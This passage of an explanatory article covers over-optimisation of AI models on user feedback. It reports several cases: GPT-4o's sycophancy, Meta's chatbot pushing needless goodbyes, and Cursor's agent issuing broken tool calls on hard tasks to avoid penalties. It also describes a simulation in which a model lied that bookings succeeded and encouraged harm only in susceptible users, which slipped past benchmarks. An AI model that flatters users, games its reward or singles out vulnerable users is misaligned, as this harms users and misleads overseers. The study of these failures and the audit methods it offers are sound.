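This correction also matters when some options have had more traffic than others. Suppose one prompt is 6 points above average after 100 ratings and another is 5 points above average after 10,000. Multiplying each lead by the share of it that is real gives 1.0 and about 2.5 points, so the second prompt is the better choice. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) applies a more elaborate version to companies that run thousands of A/B tests at once.

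### Hundreds of prompts

People rarely write more than a few prompts by hand, but a program can produce hundreds. In automatic prompt search, a language model rewrites a prompt, the program scores each new version on a set of test questions, and the highest-scoring version becomes the starting point for further rewrites.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much prompt searches overstate improvement. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four new versions per round. When the search used the same 16 questions throughout to choose between versions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 questions the search never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

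A popular search program called GEPA had the same problem. These results are from runs that chose prompts by 16 questions:

| Task | Improvement on the 16 questions | Improvement on the 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

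With 16 questions, each correct answer is worth 6.25 points, so the apparent gain in mathematics is just one more correct answer. The small set greatly exaggerated GEPA's gains, but the real improvement was no larger with 256 questions, partly because the smaller set let the search try many more prompts on the same budget.

In some large searches, the candidates differ little in quality. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 152 candidate prompts from searches on detecting toxic text in several languages. In each search, the candidate with the best test score seemed to beat the one the search had returned, by 0.021 on average. After a correction for picking the best of several noisy results, the difference was −0.001.

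Both studies scored answers against known labels, so the overstatement came from noise and could be detected with new questions. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions, which removed the average overstatement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. New user ratings would also remove the average overstatement caused by noise, but they would not remove the bias in how users rate answers.

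Bias can be much larger than noise. Wahi reports that a prompt change in a working system raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA with deliberately faulty rewards. In one test, simulated users who trusted AI rewarded the model for agreeing with their delusions, while sceptical users rewarded sensible answers. Across the tests, the search generally raised the faulty reward and lowered a separate measure of quality. The researchers had told the program to look for exploits, so the results don't show what a search would usually find. Prompts also have an advantage over training because people can read them. When the researchers deleted the instructions that described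 the exploit, quality rose again, though the reward fell.

### When a higher score means lower quality

As long as quality and bias are independent and normal, a higher score still means better quality on average. This can change if the options that users like for other reasons tend to be worse. With enough traffic to ignore noise, the slope becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \text{Cov}(Q, B)}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2\,\text{Cov}(Q, B)}$$

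The denominator is the variance of the score, which can't be negative, so the sign depends on the numerator. Choosing the higher score lowers quality, on average, when the covariance between quality and bias is negative and larger in size than the variance of quality, which means their correlation is below $-\sigma_Q/\sigma_B$.

Suppose three models would score 70%, 74% and 78% on quality alone. The weakest gains 9 points because it is very friendly, the middle one gains 4, and the strongest loses 1 because it is slow. Their scores are then 79%, 78% and 77%, which ranks them in reverse order of quality.

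This reversal requires bias to vary more than quality does, because a correlation can't be below −1. That may happen when all the options are good. If bias varies four times as much as quality, any correlation below −0.25 is enough.

### Rare but extreme bias

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, so a very high score usually reflects both some good quality and some favourable bias. They are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where a very high score most likely comes from one enormous bias.

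As a crude example of the effect, suppose that one in 100 of the prompts from the second table contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score without changing its quality. A search through 10 prompts has a 10% chance of including such a prompt, and a search through 300 has a 95% chance. A prompt with the trick almost always wins, even if its answers are ordinary. On average, the winner's quality is 1.6 points above the average prompt's in a search through 10 prompts, 1.8 with 30, 1.3 with 100 and 1.0 with 300.

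*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of this for someone who accepts only options above a very high score. If the bias is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted options falls back to that of options picked at random. If the bias is independent and light-tailed, average quality keeps rising as the threshold rises, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

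*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found that quality and score can even become negatively correlated among the top options. It also gives a rough rule that, when errors are heavy-tailed and a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. The worst case is when bad options have the most extreme biases, because selection then favours very bad ones.

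It isn't clear how often real signals behave this way. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A satisfaction rate can't exceed 100%, which limits its bias. Counts such as messages per conversation or characters kept in a file have no such limit, so optimising them is riskier.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise a proxy reward after answer quality has stopped improving or started to fall.

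Gao and colleagues drew the best-known curves of this effect, using models from the GPT-3 era. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so one large reward model supplied the "true" quality scores. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and used those as proxies. In one set of tests, called best-of-*n*, a language model wrote *n* answers to each request and the proxy picked one. As *n* grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while true quality rose, levelled off and then fell. The curve fitted

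$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *R* is the gain in true quality and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The first coefficient, *α*, gives the early gain per unit of *d*, and *β* determines how fast the proxy's errors consume it. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. The pressure builds slowly, since *d* is 1.2 for 10 answers and only 3.2 for 60,000.

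Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in quality, because with such errors quality would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in all its training examples, the proxy would also give higher scores to answers that were far too long. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results.

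Newer work confirms the pattern but shows that it isn't universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that under common conditions, true quality in best-of-*n* can change direction at most once as *n* grows. It may rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a rise and fall on school mathematics problems with several reward models. Quality kept improving when the selection method subtracted points from unfamiliar answers whose scores were uncertain.

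More feedback helps only a little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true quality reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take roughly a trillion comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the comparisons, so the errors came from the limits of the proxies and their data. Real users would add their own biases.

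### One choice and many rounds

Choosing among three fixed models applies very little of this pressure, whether an operator chooses once or a router chooses for every request, because neither can change the models' answers.

Bias accumulates when each winner becomes the starting point for the next candidates. Suppose an operator writes ten variations of its current prompt, and their quality and bias vary independently around the original's, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. With plenty of traffic, the highest-scoring variation scores about 2.2 points more than the original, and 1.1 of those points are bias. Ten such rounds add about 11 points of bias. Testing the same number of prompts in one round, by choosing the best of 100 variations, would add only 1.8.

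Quality also gains 11 points over those ten rounds, but only if there is still that much room for improvement, and there usually isn't. As a prompt approaches the best that the model can do, its variations differ less in quality, so bias makes up a growing share of each lead. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 points while that of bias stays at 1, only 20% of a lead comes from better quality.

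In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the prompt they would replace. In one group of searches with 16 questions, the scores rose by an average of 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

Collecting new feedback between rounds can help. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh human judgements would delay the fall in quality, because the proxy would learn about the new kinds of answers. Retraining would not reduce the loss from independent errors, which recur in every round.

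## Over-optimisation in deployed products

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described a live product that behaved worse in some way after they trained its model on users' reactions. These accounts involve real users, unlike most tests of routers and prompt searches. They cover only failures that companies noticed and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such failures are.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

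GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI kept adjusting its personality afterwards. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked good in separate tests, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the combination had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish the reward weights.

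Changes that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward takes 0.20 points off a flattering response and two new changes each add 0.12. With either change alone, the response still loses 0.08 points, so training discourages flattery. With both, it gains 0.04 points, so training encourages flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

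OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test of the combined model generally looked good, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well to it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs ratings, which were also the source of the new training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them in a test even if its answers have not improved.

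The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test may have missed the problem because it compared averages. Suppose the update made 95% of users 1.6 percentage points more likely to return the next day, and made the other 5% of users 10 points less likely to. Average returns would rise by one point, and the update would look better in the test. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 5% of them would be 25 million people, enough for a public outcry.

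Users on X and Reddit also began deliberately baiting ChatGPT into ridiculous answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realised. Few people in an A/B test would ask such a question, because they don't know they are testing anything.

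### HH and GG

OpenAI's account leaves out how it chose this version of the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report some of the missing details in their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

According to their report, engineers made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on users. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

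HH was therefore optimised for user approval twice, first in training, which pushed the model towards responses that users liked, and then in selection, when OpenAI picked the candidate that users liked most. Wahi treats training and selection as separate ways to exploit a faulty measure, and here both probably favoured flattery.

OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH before the release. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

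The two accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams found a single cause, too much weight on conversations that users had liked. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI conceded in a Reddit question-and-answer session that it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

The version that OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, complicates both explanations because it was sycophantic too. It had come out in late March, before the update that added the thumbs reward, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April thumbs reward may have made the sycophancy worse, but it can't be the only cause.

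An older source of user feedback may be part of the reason too. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. People involved called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions with a lot of this training hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. One person who worked on the model said it produced a "wow" bump in daily users. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

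One would expect that pattern if training had raised approval without raising accuracy. The answers may still have improved, since tests of science and reasoning are poor measures of whether an email is well written.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. The Times account casts doubt on this remedy, at least if OpenAI measures satisfaction by return visits. HH had already done well on daily returns, which take longer to collect than a thumbs-up, and some users may have returned because it flattered them.

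OpenAI also changed how it approves releases, promising to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B test looks good. Removing the flattery from the product took much longer. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5, but so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. To Vima reports that officials said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm.

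Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised, and three died. Nobody knows how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented, and OpenAI says it is unclear how far AI causes them.

Even after OpenAI had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, Altman told employees in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

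### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta, unlike OpenAI, has published a comparison of different weights on user feedback. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and training favoured the one with the highest score. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. In the A/B test that followed, each version answered at least a million prompts.

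| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | | About half as many | About half as many |

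The 95% confidence interval for the gain in hearts runs from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. The moderate version's true gain could therefore be very small.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If Meta didn't rescale the scores, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. These losses are modest, but they affect responses in general, whereas the aggressive version gained only 280 hearts per million responses.

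The new behaviour was easiest to see in the goodbyes. In one published example, the moderate version answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often send a heart as they leave.

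Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in an additional 2.1% of responses. If those responses earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million responses. The rest must have come mainly from other changes, such as the more cheerful tone that the team found with a sentiment classifier and by reading responses. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. An operator that banned the word "bye" would remove the most visible change but keep most of the increase in hearts.

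The team counted the moderate version as free of visible exploits because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. But it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. Some of the missing questions were probably empty courtesies such as "How can I help you further?", but others would have invited users to say more about a problem. In one of the published examples, the baseline asks an unhappy user what is on their mind, while the response predicted to receive hearts more often offers a list of resources.

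Reward models often favour long responses, so Meta made sure in advance that its reward model for heart reactions didn't. Response length hardly changed, but the team had no similar protection against goodbyes.

The way the team combined the rewards probably also helped the goodbyes spread. Hearts made up only 23% of the total weight in the aggressive version, but each reward had its own prompts, so on the prompts where training rewarded hearts, no helpfulness score counted against a premature goodbye. The only restraint was a general penalty for moving too far from the original model. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the same response also scores well for helpfulness. They expect this would still allow a goodbye at the natural end of a chat, but they hadn't tried it. Instead, they controlled the problem by comparing several weights and preferring the moderate one.

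They found the exploit by reading conversations, and they warn that this doesn't scale and misses subtler changes. Finding exploits is particularly hard with user feedback, because users decide what earns the reward and never write down their criteria. Biddulph and Carroll suggest a way to make such criteria visible. A model trained on the reward can act as a teacher that guides a prompt search, so that the strategies it has learned appear as written instructions. An instruction to end every message with a warm farewell would be much easier to spot than a two-percentage-point change in how often a word is used.

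### Version 12 of Meta's characters

The aggressively optimised version of Meta's chatbot received more of the user feedback it was trained to earn. With the twelfth version of Meta's AI characters, the predicted reward rose but users engaged less.

Nie and colleagues report that reward models typically scored a successful version's responses above its predecessor's between 50% and 65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons on public traffic, a large improvement, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, a decline. Internal traffic comes from people Meta asks to try the characters. The report also attributes the two figures to separate reward models, one trained on each kind of traffic.

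The seven-day A/B test measured engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of time periods in which a user engaged with the characters at all. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

An influx of casual users is unlikely to explain the fall in depth for version 12, because breadth hardly changed. Such an influx can lower the average engagement per user even when nobody engages less.

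Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the characters towards responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, as Gao and colleagues found when they selected too strongly by a proxy. Version 12 also used far more emojis, and the team changed its annotator guidelines and training data to reduce them. But emoji use had already risen sharply in version 11, one of the most successful versions, so emojis alone probably didn't cause the failure.

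The report doesn't say exactly which rewards version 12 was trained on. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward, but the failure was one of Meta's reasons for using predicted user reactions only to rank candidate responses, which suggests that version 12 was trained partly on those predictions.

Afterwards the team adopted a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed below the ceiling, and engagement rose again. This is weak evidence for 65% in particular, since there was only one failure and a ceiling of 68% would also have stopped version 12. A ceiling could also block a version that really is much better. The gap between the win rates is a more convincing warning, because a real improvement should usually raise both. Meta computes these figures before it deploys a version,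 so in future it could stop a similar version before any user sees it.

Meta's A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because it measured what users did, while training had rewarded a prediction of what people would prefer. OpenAI's test of HH could not provide the same check because its measures were so close to the training reward. Meta's test would also have missed a version that kept people chatting in ways they later regretted, and nobody has published independent grades of the conversations behind version 11's 18.2% gain.

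### How Cursor's agent avoided penalties

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live feedback much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company, describes a loop that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs automated tests and releases the new version. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Waiting time also fell by 10.3%, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

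The loop also taught Composer to avoid penalties. The agent reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1 point. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. A broken call therefore scores better than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Training can make broken calls more common without ever rewarding them, because each penalty makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely and everything else more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

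The other exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a worse choice than editing, however often Composer did it. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Without this change, the rate of edits would have dropped steeply.

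Meta's model for thumbs-ups had the opposite bias to Cursor's reward and scored clarifying questions too low. Neither signal measured whether a question was necessary. On the loan request, where the answer depends on how the borrower repays, Meta's reward would favour a guess and Cursor's would favour a question. Cursor's reward would also favour a question when nothing in the request was unclear.

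Cursor's Tab model also gets a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion, which works because developers can keep typing without one. An agent that doesn't make a code change it was asked for has failed, so a reward of zero was too high.

### Whether real users make exploits easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live feedback gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each exploit helps developers find a flaw to fix.

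Cursor's Federico Cassano gives some support for the point about simulations in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says that models can sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and then try tricks to raise their reward. Training on real sessions avoids the mismatch between the training environment and actual use.

Cursor's examples offer less support for the part about users. The company says that its monitoring caught the excessive clarifying questions, but it doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls. It doesn't mention complaints in either case. Broken calls may well have annoyed users, but that couldn't lower the reward while Cursor was discarding those examples.

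The argument also depends on the researchers' stated condition that the reward truly captures what users want, in which case raising it leads to a better model. The reward can be exploited only where it fails to capture what users want, so this condition assumes that the problem doesn't exist. Real users also helped to select HH, and they gave more hearts to the chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

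The claim is most plausible for exploits that obviously leave the task undone. A developer who asks for a change and gets a question or an error knows at once that the code hasn't changed. The claim is much less plausible for flattery, which people enjoy, or for hidden bugs, which they may not find for days. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of an edit, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. If a type of bug took a week to surface, Cursor could by then have released more than 30 further versions trained on feedback that counted the faulty code as a success.

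### Models that singled out susceptible users

Five months before OpenAI withdrew HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in a simulation what can happen when users can't see a failure or reward something that harms them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Each round of training used conversations with the latest version, as it would if a company kept deploying and retraining its chatbot.

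In one setting, the model had to book a flight or a similar service with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it ignored the failure and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them despite its initial safety training. When the researchers had only 2% of users reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice, which earned the most thumbs-ups from both groups.

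Such behaviour barely changes an average. If the model harms 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. If only one conversation in 20 touches on a dangerous topic, the share of harmful conversations falls to 0.1%, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 has a 37% chance of finding none.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too, with the trained models scoring about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all.

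Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used a language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, although the model stopped lying about bookings, it more often steered users away from making one, which is harder for a judge or a user to recognise as a failure. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

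The experiment shows what training can produce when some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how often real users do so. No people took part. The descriptions of the susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the results held without such hints. The researchers acknowledge that another of their settings, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

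Deployed products have vulnerable users and can give a model information that could help it single them out. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. ChatGPT's memory gives the model information about each user, and OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's training singled out vulnerable people.

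A router could produce the same pattern without training the models. If a contextual bandit's features include a user's history and its options include a flattering model, it will learn to route users who reward flattery to that model. Its average thumbs-up rate will rise, and most users will notice no change.

### How long detection took

The published dates for three versions allow at least a rough estimate of how long the problem lasted before the company recognised it. For GG, the estimated period runs from its release in late March to Altman's admission after HH failed.

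| Product | Pressure | Symptom | What exposed it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, version GG | Reportedly, training on millions of users' choices between two responses | Flattery | Attention to HH, its successor | About a month |
| GPT-4o, version HH | Thumbs reward in training, then selection by A/B test | More extreme flattery | Testers before release, then public complaints and monitoring | Two days after full release |
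| Meta's chatbot, aggressive version | Hearts as 23% of the reward weight | Needless goodbyes, half as many follow-up questions | Researchers who read conversations | Not published |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Training up to a predicted win rate of 70.7% | Depth of engagement down 2.9% | A/B test | Up to seven days |
| Composer, broken tool calls | Live training, with a new version as often as every five hours | Invalid calls on hard tasks | Not published | Not published |
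| Composer, clarifying questions | The same live training | Fewer edits | Monitoring | Not published |

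## Checks that expose a misleading proxy

OpenAI tested HH on users before releasing it, and HH did well because the test measured the same approval that training had rewarded. A useful check must measure something that a friendlier tone or a better-placed feedback button can't easily change. Grades from experts who look up the facts come closest, but they are expensive, so operators also need cheaper checks.

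### Grading a random sample

An *audit sample* is a set of responses that the operator draws at random from each serving option and gives to experts to grade for answer quality. The graders shouldn't see the model's name, its price, the user's rating or a follow-up such as "perfect, thanks!" For the loan question, they would calculate the interest themselves and mark $3,360 as wrong, even if many borrowers had copied it.

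The responses to be graded have to be drawn at random because those that users reject contain more errors than average. Reading rejected responses is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often a model or prompt is wrong. If 2% of requests are about medicine, a random sample of 500 responses includes only about ten on that topic. An operator can draw extra responses on a risky topic like this if it knows each response's chance of selection and weights the grades accordingly.

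If a router sends harder requests to the expensive model, the operator should audit randomly assigned requests. The operator can also have every candidate model or prompt answer the same stored requests, since graders can read answers that no user saw.

An expert audit of 500 answers takes about 42 hours at five minutes per answer. If 74% of the answers are good, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points on either side. Detecting a difference between 74% and 79% with 80% power takes about 1,100 graded answers for each model or prompt. An audit can miss rare harms, and experts may misjudge what the user wanted. In Miroyan and colleagues' study, experts disagreed with the person who asked the question about a third of the time.

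### Adding a cheap predictor

A model judge, or any other program that predicts expert grades, can score all of the traffic for much less money. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the audit sample to correct the predictor's average:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g_j - f_j\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted grade of response *i*, $g_j$ is the experts' grade of audited response *j*, *N* is the number of responses and *n* is the number audited. The second term is the predictor's average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any judge error rates and any audit sample size.

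Suppose a predictor labels 82% of 100,000 answers as good. It also labels 82% of the 500 audited answers as good, but the experts accept only 74% of them. The predictor overestimates by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 8 = 74%. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.4 / √500, or 1.8 points, since sampling variation in the 100,000 predictions adds almost nothing.

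The predictor hardly helped here. The experts' grades alone also give 74%, with a standard error of 2.0 points, and reducing that error to 1.8 points without the predictor would have taken about 600 grades instead of 500. The predictor helps more when the audit contains unusually easy questions by chance. If the predictor had rated 85% of the audited answers as good and the experts had accepted 77%, the corrected estimate would still be 74%.

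A yes-or-no judge produces an error of that size if it is wrong about 17% of the time. Its accuracy of about 83% is only about 9 percentage points higher than the 74% it would get by approving every answer.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert grades a judge is worth. It applies to a refined version of the method that gives less weight to a poor judge:

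$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - n/N\right)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. In the example *ρ*² is about 0.28, so 500 grades do the work of about 700. With a *ρ*² of 0.6 they would do the work of about 1,240. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.4. The four models that Türkmen and Keleş compared with Trendyol's shoppers had kappas between 0.15 and 0.27, so they would be of little use for estimating shopper satisfaction.

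Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert grades per option. That is enough for the correction to work, but not for a precise estimate, since 30 grades with the same errors give a standard error of about 7 points. The operator must also tune the judge on answers outside the audit. Otherwise the judge fits the audited answers better than others, and its measured error is too small.

### Biased judges

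Model judges tend to favour long answers, confident answers and answers written by the same model. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this last bias in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using programming tasks with answers that unit tests could check. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, its scores were 6.5 points too high even after calibration.

A judge's raw scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81, normally considered excellent, led to false alarms in about 37% of comparisons between equally good options, instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one option looks statistically significant. The corrected tests kept the false alarm rate near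 5%.

Measuring a judge's errors on one model and applying the same correction to others saves expert time, but it can go badly wrong, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In that study, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their responses.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% confidence interval |
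|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered correction for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's *J*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The shared correction divides by *J*, so with a *J* of 0.2, an error of 3 points in the approval rate becomes an error of 15 points. Separate corrections picked the right model but made its lead three times too large.

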